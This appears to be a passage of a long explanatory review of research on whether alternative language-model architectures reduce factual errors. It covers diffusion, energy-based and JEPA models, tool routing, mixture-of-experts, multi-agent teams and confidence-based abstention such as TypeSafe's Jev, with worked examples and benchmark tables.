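*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared LLaDA 8B with Llama 3 8B, and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B, the token-by-token model whose weights Dream started from. None of the four was instruction-tuned. The models answered 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, wrote long answers to 250 prompts, and described 2,000 invented species and medicines. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the results and agreed with human graders about 88% of the time.

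The shares of wrong answers and the hallucination rates below are calculated from the published figures, using the definition in AA-Omniscience.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Long answers: claims supported | Invented names treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.3% | 61.0% | 28.7% | 68% | 40.8% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 3.9% | 74.7% | 21.4% | 78% | 27.1% | 87.1% |
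| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1% | 72.8% | 18.1% | 80% | 37.6% | 94.1% |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 6.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% | 71% | 34.5% | 98.5% |

Guo and Tan conclude that diffusion models hallucinate more. They define the hallucination rate as the share of given answers that were wrong, and it was higher for the diffusion model in both pairs. Measured as a share of all questions, the rate in the second pair was lower for Dream than for Qwen, because Dream declined more questions and so gave fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones.

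Training data probably explains much of the difference between LLaDA and Llama. LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall across 16 models improved with the number of parameters and with how well the training data covered a topic. A model trained on less than a sixth as much text should recall fewer obscure facts, whatever order it generates tokens in. On MMLU, which depends less on rare names and dates, the two models scored almost the same (65.9 and 65.4).

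Dream and Qwen are a better match, and the gap between them is smaller. But turning Qwen into a diffusion model took further training, which may have overwritten some facts, as Guo and Tan acknowledge. To separate the effect of diffusion from that of the extra training, researchers would need to train Qwen on the same extra text while it still wrote token by token.

Stricter comparisons exist but provide little evidence about factual reliability. Nie and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter LLaDA and a token-by-token model with the same architecture and data, then compared larger pairs of slightly different sizes. Overall, LLaDA performed about as well on six general tasks, including MMLU. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same data and computing budget, but with only 50 million tokens of children's stories. The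 diffusion model wrote more varied stories with more grammatical errors, and the experiment did not test factual accuracy.

The closest thing to a test of generation order alone comes from models that describe images. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran one diffusion model, Dimple, in its normal mode and in a mode that imitates token-by-token generation. In the normal mode, 19.6% of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture, and 13.8% of its outputs had language errors. In the token-by-token mode, these rates fell to 16.2% and 2.0%. The weights were the same, so the generation method caused the difference. However, another diffusion model, Dream-VL, had the lowest rate of invented objects of any model in the study (11.7%, against 14.0% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B). Both results concern faithfulness to an image, so they don't show how well the models recall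 facts.

### Why long answers did not improve

In long answers, both diffusion models had a lower share of supported claims than their counterparts, even though this was where diffusion models were expected to have their biggest advantage. Guo and Tan attribute this to the rule that a kept token never changes, which means an early mistake can distort everything written around it.

They also varied the number of rounds from 128 to 1,024. LLaDA's long answers did not improve with more rounds, apparently because it filled the blanks mostly from left to right. Dream filled them in a freer order and improved with every increase. Even with 1,024 rounds, one for each token, Dream scored 0.340 on a measure that combines accuracy and coverage, below Qwen's 0.387.

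Many of the faulty outputs were visibly broken. Guo and Tan examined 200 of them and found that 60% of LLaDA's contained text that never formed meaningful words. In 58% of Dream's, the answer switched to an unrelated subject, such as a coding tutorial. This can happen when the model fills a later blank with a common but irrelevant word and then writes text that leads up to it. Readers would notice these errors more easily than a wrong date, so the errors may be less deceptive than ordinary hallucinations, but they still make the model less useful.

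Instruction training made the results harder to interpret. In long answers, 95% of the instruction-trained Dream's claims were supported, but only because it made just 23 claims in total, compared with 13,281 for Qwen. LLaDA2.0-mini, a newer diffusion model, treated 39% of the invented names as real, compared with 80% for Ling-mini-2.0, the token-by-token model it came from. LLaDA2.0-mini began nearly half of its refusals with the same stock phrase, so it may simply have learned to refuse more readily. Its accuracy on the short questions was almost the same as Ling's (9.5% and 9.0%).

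### Letting the model edit its draft

A newer model, *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026), removes the rule against changing kept tokens. It uses two probability thresholds. It fills a blank if its best prediction passes one threshold, and replaces an existing token if a different token passes the other. With an editing threshold of 0.9, it would replace "Percy" with "Mary" once it gave "Mary" a probability above 0.9. Editing won't correct the name if the model's weights make "Percy" the more probable token.

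The model writes in blocks and normally edits only the current one, but an optional setting lets it edit earlier ones too. Bie and colleagues found that this setting raised scores, mainly in reasoning and coding.

The Ling models are the best baseline here. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes how Ant Group converted them to diffusion by gradually enlarging the block from 1 token, which is ordinary token-by-token writing, to 4,096, and then shrinking it to a small size such as 32. These are the TriviaQA scores of the instruction-trained versions:

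| Total parameters | Ling (token by token) | LLaDA2.0 (no editing) | LLaDA2.1 (editing, quality mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 55.6 | 51.3 | 54.2 |
| 100 billion | 69.8 | 66.9 | 72.9 |

Both models lost a few points in the conversion. LLaDA2.1 recovered most of the loss at the smaller size and scored 3 points above Ling at the larger size. This is the best published result for diffusion on a factual test. But LLaDA2.1 also had further training, including a new reinforcement learning stage, so editing may account for little of the gain. Running the same model with editing switched off would help show how much editing contributes, as would testing it on long answers, where editing should matter most. Guo and Tan leave such tests of error-correcting diffusion models to future work.

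Editing can also do harm. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, points out that LLaDA2.1 learned to edit by repairing random substitutions, which might turn "Mary Shelley" into "bicycle Shelley". In use, it has to correct its own fluent errors, such as "Percy Shelley", which are harder to spot. Yao retrained the smaller LLaDA2.1 model on mistakes from its own drafts. Accuracy generally improved, and the model edited less and was less prone to excessive self-correction before short factual answers.

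### What Mercury 3 adds

Inception released Mercury 3 in October 2026. According to the company's *Diffusion at Scale*, the model is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury, outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks, and generates over 1,000 tokens per second. The Mercury models are also transformers, as Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues (2025) explain in their report on the first version.

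Mercury 3 shows that diffusion can compete with fast commercial models, but the claim about correcting hallucinations needs to be tested on factual questions. The original launch post supported that claim only with coding benchmarks. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Inception* page listed Mercury 2 and 2.5 but not Mercury 3, so it had no AA-Omniscience score for Mercury 3 to compare with Claude's or Gemini's.

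As with hybrid models, efficiency could reduce errors indirectly. Inception says Mercury 3 is 4 to 8 times as fast as those two rivals and describes search products in which it reads dozens of documents while the user waits. A fair test would compare it with a token-by-token model that has the same search tool and time limit.

### Scoring answers with an energy

An energy-based model gives each pair of question and answer a single number, called the energy, which is lower when the two fit together better. It answers by searching for something with low energy. Energies correspond to relative probabilities:

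p(answer | question) ∝ exp(−E(question, answer))

If "Mary Shelley" has an energy of 1 and "Percy Shelley" has an energy of 2, "Mary Shelley" is e (about 2.7) times as probable.

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, built such a model from transformer layers. It starts with a random prediction ŷ, computes how the energy would change if ŷ changed slightly, and moves ŷ downhill:

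new ŷ = ŷ − (step size) × (gradient of E with respect to ŷ)

The model repeats this until the energy stops falling, so it can spend more steps on a harder prediction. In the text version, ŷ is a set of probabilities for the next token, so the model still writes one token at a time. It does not score whole answers the way LeCun proposes.

Gladstone and colleagues argue that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and that a learned checker may work better on unfamiliar problems. They report that their design improved up to 35% faster than a strong standard transformer as training was scaled up. Extra computation while answering improved its language modelling by 29% more than it improved the transformer's. These results measure text prediction, which is a poor guide to factual accuracy.

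Checking a maze solution is easier than finding one, because anyone can follow a proposed path and see whether it hits a wall. Checking who wrote a novel requires already having the fact, either from the checker's weights or from an outside source. Nothing in the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" rules out Percy Shelley, a writer of the right period with the right surname. If the checker's training text contains a common error, the checker will give that error a low energy. Low energy therefore means that an answer fits the question and the training text, not that it is true.

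An energy function is one way to separate true statements from plausible false ones, so it has the same difficulty that Kalai and colleagues describe. If the training data never mentions a person's birthday, the function should give every date about the same energy.

That could still be useful, since a model could decline to answer when many answers have similar energies. Gladstone and colleagues present the ability to express uncertainty as an advantage of the design, but showing that it reduces false answers would require testing energy as a rule for when to abstain. An ordinary transformer can also provide an energy score. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut et al., 2026) computed energies from the outputs of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models and looked for mismatches between consecutive steps that should agree in theory. The method was competitive at detecting hallucinations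 on nine benchmarks without extra training, though it doesn't supply the right answer when it detects an error.

Kona, from the company Logical Intelligence, is closer to LeCun's proposal. *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning*, published by the company, explains that Kona generates a complete chain of reasoning at once. It defines low energy as "more consistent with constraints / objectives" and says the energy can also show which step breaks a constraint. In January 2026, Logical Intelligence announced that pilots would begin and that LeCun had joined its leadership. Its public demonstration at the time was sudoku. The rules of sudoku fully determine whether a solution is right, so success there is evidence about reasoning under constraints, not about recall of facts.

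### Predicting meanings instead of words

LeCun also argues that models should predict an abstract representation of what comes next and ignore details that nobody could predict. His proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the known part of the data into a vector, another turns the missing part into a vector, and a predictor tries to get from one to the other:

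loss = distance( predictor(vector of known part), vector of missing part )

Training also needs a safeguard, because the networks could otherwise reach a perfect score by giving everything the same vector.

Representing a whole sentence as a vector can lose the details that make it factually correct. "Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818" and the same sentence with 1819 mean nearly the same thing, so their vectors may be nearly identical, but only the first is true. KBLaM had a similar problem when it compressed names and numbers into fixed-size vectors.

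LLM-JEPA applies the idea to existing language models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. It adds a JEPA loss to ordinary next-token training, using pairs that express the same thing in two ways, such as a description and the matching code. The trained model still generates text one token at a time. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports that LLM-JEPA beat ordinary fine-tuning on writing search patterns, solving school mathematics problems and writing database queries, but none of these tasks tests factual recall.

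*ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026), a successor to LLM-JEPA, does include a factual test. It adds a memory of earlier training pairs that the model revisits as it learns, and it outperformed LLM-JEPA on four datasets, including the closed-book form of Natural Questions. But both models use the JEPA loss, so the improvement comes from the replayed examples and doesn't show whether predicting in an abstract space helps with facts. The paper lacks the baseline that would test this, an ordinary transformer with the same replay.

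Meta's Large Concept Models, from 2024, predict whole sentences. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, the model predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a decoder turns that vector into text. Meta tested them mainly on writing summaries and expanding them into longer texts, tasks that test faithfulness to a given text more than recall of facts.

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) tested a related design that predicts concepts, each covering several tokens, and keeps a token-level model for the wording. Adding 2, 6 or 10 concept layers raised the average score on nine tests by 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 points. These gains are small and didn't grow steadily with the number of layers, so they are weak evidence that the design improves factual accuracy.

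Other models reason in vectors before producing an answer. One is BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway, which also uses a recurrent memory. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* covered the model in August 2026, including the claim that it signals a "post-transformer" era. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that it solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with two attempts at each, for about $0.0007 per puzzle. That is a new best for the cost, but each puzzle includes the examples needed to work out its rule, so the model doesn't have to recall any facts. Pathway lists language as a future extension.

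## Does dividing the work among separate modules reduce errors?

A modular system splits a task among components such as a language model, a database and a calculator. This prevents errors that one component can reliably avoid, such as wrong arithmetic, but the added steps can introduce other errors. Dividing the work among several copies of a language model has mostly been no better than giving a single model the same amount of computation.

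### Routing a question to the right tool

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), from the company AI21 Labs, proposed the best-known early design. A neural network called a router reads each question and sends it to one of several "experts". Some experts are language models, and others are ordinary software, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a link to a company's database. One expert's output can become another's input, and questions that suit none of them go to a general language model. AI21's chief scientist, Yoav Levine, explained in TechTalks' *AI21 Labs' mission to make large language models get their facts right* that neural networks shouldn't have to learn some functions at all.

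Suppose someone asks how old Mary Shelley was when *Frankenstein* came out. An error can enter at each step:

1. **Routing.** The router has to recognise that the question needs two dates and a subtraction. If it picks the general language model instead, the answer comes from memory.
2. **Query.** The system asks the database for Shelley's birth and the book's publication. A careless query for "Frankenstein" could return the 1931 film.
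3. **Lookup.** The database returns 1797 and 1818. If it listed only the revised edition, it would return 1831.
4. **Calculation.** The calculator subtracts and gets 21. The arithmetic is right but the answer is wrong. Shelley was 20, because the book appeared in January and her birthday was in August.
5. **Writing.** The language model puts the result into a sentence, and can still misstate it.

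If each step goes right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain goes right only 90% of the time.

To test the handover to the calculator, Karpas and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to turn questions into calculator inputs, so every wrong answer came from passing on the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. After training on one-digit additions only, the system added numbers of up to nine digits without error. GPT-3, which did the sums itself, fell from 80% accuracy on three-digit numbers to 9% on five-digit ones. However, a system trained on digits got only 16% right when the questions spelled the numbers out as words. A version trained on words handled both forms. With the calculator doing the arithmetic, the model only had to translate the questions, which was easier but still needed careful training.

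### Learning when to call a tool

A separate router isn't essential. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a language model, GPT-J, to write its own tool calls:

1. After seeing a few examples, the model inserts possible calls into ordinary web text. In "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", it might add Calculator(400 / 1400) before "29%".
2. Software runs each call and records the result, here 0.29.
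3. The software keeps a call only if the result makes the next few words easier to predict:

   loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ threshold

4. The model trains on the text with the surviving calls in place. When it later writes a call of its own, the software pauses it, runs the tool and inserts the result.

The filter in step 3 scores a result by how much it improves prediction, not by whether it is true. A search for "Fast train success" returned an irrelevant article about a song, but the search scored higher than a correct translation because the article happened to make an advertisement easier to predict.

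| System | T-REx (facts) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | ASDiv (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, tools off | 34.9 | 12.6 | 46.7 | 14.8 |
| Toolformer | 53.5 | 17.7 | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| GPT-3, no tools | 39.8 | 22.6 | 65.9 | 14.0 |

With tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, on arithmetic and on T-REx, but not on the two sets of trivia questions. Much of the difference comes from which tools Toolformer had for each test. On T-REx it could query Atlas, a retrieval model. Schick and colleagues disabled Atlas for the trivia questions because Atlas had been trained on Natural Questions, which left Toolformer with a simple Wikipedia search that it could use only once per question. GPT-3 had no tools, so this comparison doesn't show how much a larger model would gain from them.

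The model also had to determine when to call a tool. With ordinary decoding, it called one for 40% of the T-REx statements. It completed 44% of the remaining statements correctly, compared with 35% of all statements when tools were turned off, so it tended to rely on memory where its memory was more accurate. Even so, making it call a tool for nearly every statement raised its overall score from 47.8 to 53.5.

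### Adding a checker

Another way to divide the work is to have one module propose an answer and a second check it. The checker can be a fact-checking model, which splits the answer into claims and compares each with evidence; a logic engine, which applies explicit rules; or a proof checker, which verifies that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines.

Suppose a share q of the generator's answers are wrong. The checker misses a share m of the wrong answers and raises a false alarm on a share f of the right ones. Among the answers that pass,

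error rate = qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − f))

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. The automated grader in Guo and Tan's study of diffusion models agreed with people about 88% of the time, so 12% is a plausible rate for both kinds of mistake.

| Misses | False alarms | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | No checker | 800 | 200 | 20% |
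| 12% | 12% | 704 | 24 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 12% | 704 | 100 | 12.4% |
| 12% | 40% | 480 | 24 | 4.8% |
| 0% | 12% | 704 | 0 | 0% |

The checker's misses mostly determine how many false statements reach the user, while its false alarms mostly withhold right answers. The loss of right answers matters more as generators improve. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a checker that missed 12% of wrong answers and flagged 12% of right ones would withhold 114 right answers and 44 wrong ones.

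The checker may also miss more of the errors that seem most plausible. If it was trained on the same text as the generator, it may make the same mistakes, so "Percy Shelley" could pass far more often than 12% of the time.

Letting the generator try again after a rejection makes the checker's misses more dangerous. If the generator doesn't have the fact, every attempt is wrong, and the checker could miss any of them. With an independent 12% chance of missing each wrong answer, the checker would pass at least one of ten 72% of the time. If the checker never missed, the generator could try thousands of times without a wrong answer getting through.

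A proof checker comes close to that. It needs no knowledge of the world, because it only tests each step against fixed rules. *WybeCoder* (2026) repeatedly attempts to generate programs together with proofs that they are correct. One version splits the proof into subgoals for several agents. It used extra computation well up to about 1,200 model calls, after which starting a second, independent copy worked better. For agents working in sequence, a second copy became the better choice after about 22 calls. Even with a perfect proof, the formal statement may not match what the user meant.

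Most facts can't be proved this way. A logic engine with the rule that nobody publishes a book before being born would reject 1790 as the date of *Frankenstein*, but it would accept 1819, which is also wrong. To catch that error, the checker needs a source with the right date, and its results are then subject to the source's gaps and mistakes.

Cossio argues that models need external safeguards, citing Xu and colleagues' theorem that hallucination is inevitable. But the theorem applies equally to a model paired with a checking program.

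### Experts trained on separate data

Some researchers divide the network itself by subject. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models don't, despite the name, because nobody assigns their experts a subject. The router learns during training which experts to use, usually with a penalty for using them unevenly.

The resulting specialisation is weak. *RouterInterp* (2026) examined a recent model and found that most experts received text from each source roughly in proportion to that source's share of the collection. An earlier study of Mixtral had concluded that routing follows syntax more than topic. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) also describes routing as only weakly related to the subject areas people would recognise. However, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked at individual neurons and found some preferences. For every subject and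 layer, some experts had more than the expected share of neurons specialised in that subject.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) gave each expert its own data so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their documents. The method starts from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward layers and trains the copy on private data, while the original layers and the attention layers stay fixed. Because every copy is trained alongside the same public model, the copies can later work together. A router then joins them, using an average vector for each owner's documents to match text to the copies.

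*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) introduced BAR, which extends the method to later stages of training, with experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) let subjects emerge without labels by restricting all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts. In the table, Gen5 is an average of five tests: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and three that test reading of a supplied text.

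| Modular system | Compared with | Test | Comparison model | Modular system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo, eight experts | The public model it started from | Gen5 | 58.8 | 59.8 |
| BAR, five experts | The model it started from | SimpleQA | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| BAR, five experts | The model it started from | PopQA | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| EMO | Ordinary mixture of experts, same data | Gen5 | 59.7 | 57.9 |

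These results don't suggest that separate experts recall many more facts. The large gains were in other areas, such as mathematics, where FlexOlmo's score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and BAR's score on school problems doubled. BAR had no expert for general knowledge, so a small loss there isn't surprising. Training one model on the new subjects in sequence caused a larger loss, lowering its PopQA score to 18.4.

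A model trained jointly on all the data is a harder baseline for FlexOlmo to beat. In a smaller experiment with four experts, an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same data with twice the compute scored 60.2 on Gen5, and FlexOlmo scored 59.8. With 100 questions per test, that difference is too small to distinguish the two models. Across all the tests, the ordinary mixture scored 51.5 and FlexOlmo 47.8. When the ordinary mixture was trained with the same compute as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored lower than FlexOlmo.

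Separate experts are more useful for controlling what a model contains. Removing FlexOlmo's news expert lowered its news-writing score but hardly affected unrelated tasks. EMO lost about 1 point on subject tests when it kept only the most relevant quarter of its experts, while the ordinary mixture-of-experts model lost about 10.

### The neurosymbolic case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for thirty years that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic systems. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he describes symbolic AI as using variables, logic and explicit knowledge, often in databases, as ordinary software does.

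His technical argument is about generalisation. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he recalls training small networks to output whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers. The networks handled new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Even binary numbers all end in 0, so the training data contained no examples of a final 1. A one-line program can copy any number because its rule applies to a variable. GPT-3's sharp drop in accuracy on five-digit sums looks like the same weakness.

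*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) argues that scaling is not enough and that neurosymbolic designs are the most promising route for uses that need structured knowledge, explanations and trust. d'Avila Garcez, a professor at City St George's in London, applies the argument to hallucination, which he considers intractable in language models. He gives the example of ChatGPT falsely accusing a US law professor of sexual harassment. He writes that OpenAI seems to have remedied this by stopping ChatGPT from answering questions about the law professor.

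The successes that supporters cite are mostly in reasoning. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) pointed to two Google DeepMind systems that pair neural networks with formal mathematics. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he later praised a hybrid planner that used nearly 100 times less energy than its neural rival, but added that the planner was built for one purpose and that the approach is "not a panacea".

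One reply is that a transformer that runs code and queries databases is already such a system, and Marcus agrees. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argues that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, such as in the coding agent Claude Code. Marcus (2026) calls the trend "absolute vindication". Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about who was right rather than what to build.

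It is still unclear whether symbolic structure that designers build in beats a transformer that chooses its own tools. For recalling facts, the symbolic part is usually a database, and the evidence from KARLA was mixed. Querying the database clearly beat putting the facts in the prompt on PopQA, but not on most of the biography tests.

### One model or several at the same cost

Many recent modular systems combine several language models with roles such as planner, fact finder and critic. These systems use more computation than one model answering once, so a fair test must let the single model use the same amount.

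*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of multi-agent team on questions that require several facts about the world. It used four different models and gave each system the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, two debating agents 38.0% and a chain of agents 37.6%. The teams did better with only 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an apparent exception on one set of questions, where the chain scored 66% and the single agent 60%. Tran and Kiela warn that Gemini's interface doesn't control reasoning length reliably, which can inflate a team's results.

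They also offer a theoretical reason. The messages that agents send are derived from the full context, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does:

I(answer; context) ≥ I(answer; messages)

Here, *I* measures how much information one variable gives about another. The argument depends on the single model making good use of everything in its context. Teams may match it when the context is long or full of distractions.

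*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found that the result often depends on the choice of baseline. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a vote among the agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. Across the audit, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they showed no advantage over repeated sampling.

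Results are similar for agents that carry out tasks. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team of agents scored 1.5 points higher than a single agent with the same number of model calls, a difference well within what chance could produce. With two to three times as much computation, the team only tied with the single agent.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found the opposite on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions. At similar compute, debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting, and a mixture of agents scored 2.7 points higher than voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found no such gain on the same test. The results may differ because the mixture combined different models, which may have learned different facts, while his experiment used only one.

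These comparisons provide little evidence about systems like MRKL, whose modules have their own tools. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues on tasks with tools, in which the benefit of using a team of agents levelled off once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. To test factual reliability, researchers would give one model the same calculator, database and search engine as the modular system, then count wrong and declined answers for both.

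Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that communication can add information only if the modules start with different evidence, but different evidence is not enough. He tested agents on Hidden Profile, a task in which each agent holds part of the evidence and the group has to combine it to choose among four options. The debating agents scored below chance and worse than agents that received messages about unrelated content.

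## Can a model be built to decline or to give only restricted answers?

A model can make fewer false statements by declining questions it would probably get wrong. To do that, it needs a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones, and some researchers add parts to the network to produce one. Others build models that can only choose answers from a list. In tests from September 2026, an ordinary transformer choosing from the same list produced confidence scores that were almost as useful.

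### Coverage and error

In selective answering, every answer gets a confidence score, and software withholds answers that score below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that still get an answer. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 questions with these invented results:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 384 | 16 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 240 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 124 | 76 |
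| Below 0.5 | 30 | 70 |

With a threshold of 0.5, users get 748 right answers and 152 wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 0.7 halves the wrong answers to 76, but withholds 124 right ones and cuts coverage from 90% to 70%. The change is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of a right one.

A perfect confidence score would let through all 778 right answers and none of the wrong ones. It could not raise the number of right answers above 778, because declining adds no knowledge. Retrieval can raise that number by giving the model information it lacks.

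The score doesn't have to be calibrated to be useful. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts) points out that calibration is largely separate from a model's ability to detect its own errors. If the model above gave every answer a confidence of 0.778, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is always 10 points too confident can still rank its answers well, and its users only need to set a higher threshold.

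### Where a confidence score can come from

The probabilities that a transformer already computes are the measure of its doubt that takes the least extra computation. In free text, they reflect doubt about both the fact and the wording, because a true sentence can continue in several ways. If the prompt lists the candidate answers as A, B and C and asks only for a letter, most of the doubt about wording disappears.

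A transformer can also state its confidence in words. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that such statements tend to be overconfident.

An uncertainty head is a small network added to a transformer that uses the transformer's internal vectors to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) describes two open systems with such heads. Laya, which has 421 million parameters, scores each permitted answer and has a separate output for whether to act on the answer or pass the case on. AnyJev can fit a head to vectors from the middle of an existing language model, using only 100 to 300 labelled examples.

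Laya's training uses a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to an honest probability. One example is the Brier score, which measures squared error. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while stating 1.0 gives 0.30.

Epistemic neural networks, which Ian Osband and colleagues proposed in 2021, try to separate two kinds of doubt. Nobody can predict a fair coin, however much data they have, but a model unsure who wrote a novel may just need more data. The design adds a small network, the epinet, which takes a random input z:

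prediction = base(x) + epinet(features of x, z)

The software runs the epinet with several values of z and compares the predictions. Training makes the predictions similar where data is plentiful and leaves them different elsewhere. If every run gives Mary Shelley and Percy Shelley 50% each, the network has learned that the evidence is evenly balanced. If half the runs give Mary 95% and the other half give Percy 95%, the average is the same, but the disagreement suggests that the network lacks data. Using an epinet takes much less computation than training many separate networks to compare. However, the original experiments used synthetic data and images, so they don't show whether an epinet reduces factual errors in text. Every run could also make the same mistake if the training text often repeats it.

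Added heads have had little advantage over an ordinary transformer's probabilities in the few matched tests. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 early papers on models that return a probability for each answer on a list. In one, Yu and Yao gave a dedicated head and an ordinary output layer the same base network, data and training budget, and both reached 76.1% accuracy. In another, by Ren and colleagues, a model trained to give probabilities ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 97.2% of the time, compared with 95.0% for a model trained to write its answer. After a simple correction, the two were equally well calibrated. Tang and Zheng conclude that the base network and its training seem to matter more than the kind of output. These were classification tasks, and the result might be different for obscure facts.

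### Jev cannot invent text, but it can be wrong

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a commercial model that never writes text. The company's founder claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that Jev "can't hallucinate".

A developer sends Jev some text and one or more questions. Each answer can be a choice from up to 255 options, a position on a scale, or a yes or no. Jevals' *What Is Jev?* (2026) gives an example in which a customer complained that a third payout had failed that week. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle the message and 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day.

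If Jev has to choose who wrote *Frankenstein* from Mary Shelley, Percy Shelley and Bram Stoker, it cannot return "Mary Stoker", but it can return "Percy Shelley". A chatbot would make the same factual error by writing that name in a sentence. Neely (2026) argues in *TypeSafe AI Jev* that "no hallucinations" is close to true by definition once a model can produce only fixed labels.

The list itself can cause errors. If it omits Mary Shelley, the probabilities of the remaining names still add up to one. Adding "none of these" helps but doesn't prevent every error. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, gave Jev 150 categories of customer request plus an option for requests that fitted none of them. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of those requests and wrongly put the rest into one of the 150 categories.

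Jev can sort messages or check a proposed fact, but to answer an open question it needs another system to suggest candidate answers first. In the same study, it averaged 78.6% across eleven sources when checking claims against documents, on a measure that weights supported and unsupported claims equally.

### How reliable are Jev's probabilities?

TypeSafe wants answers given an 80% probability to be right about 80% of the time, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. The company calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but has not published the reward, the training data or the architecture. Hume (2026), in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, sent Jev 10,000 requests and inferred from the response times and other clues that it is probably a transformer with a different output stage, though Hume calls this speculative. TypeSafe's own evaluations compare Jev with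 the average answer of two leading models, so they measure agreement with those models rather than truth.

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev against human labels and answer keys on 37 datasets. When they pooled the answers from 22 sets of multiple-choice tasks, Jev's stated probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Some gaps were large. On a test of emotions in short texts, Jev was right 58.5% of the time and its probabilities were off by 28 points. It was overconfident on 20 of the 22 sets.

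Islam got similar results with 1,232 messages to a bank, which Jev sorted into 77 categories. It was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.881. Answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, which leaves about 13 errors that no threshold could filter out. To make 95% of the accepted answers correct, the bank would have to send about two-fifths of the messages to a person.

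A harder case for Jev is a question where the evidence favours no answer. In a test that Islam cites, Jev predicted 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19% of the time. It should have given each face about 17%. TypeSafe doesn't sell Jev for predicting dice rolls, but facts absent from training present a similar problem.

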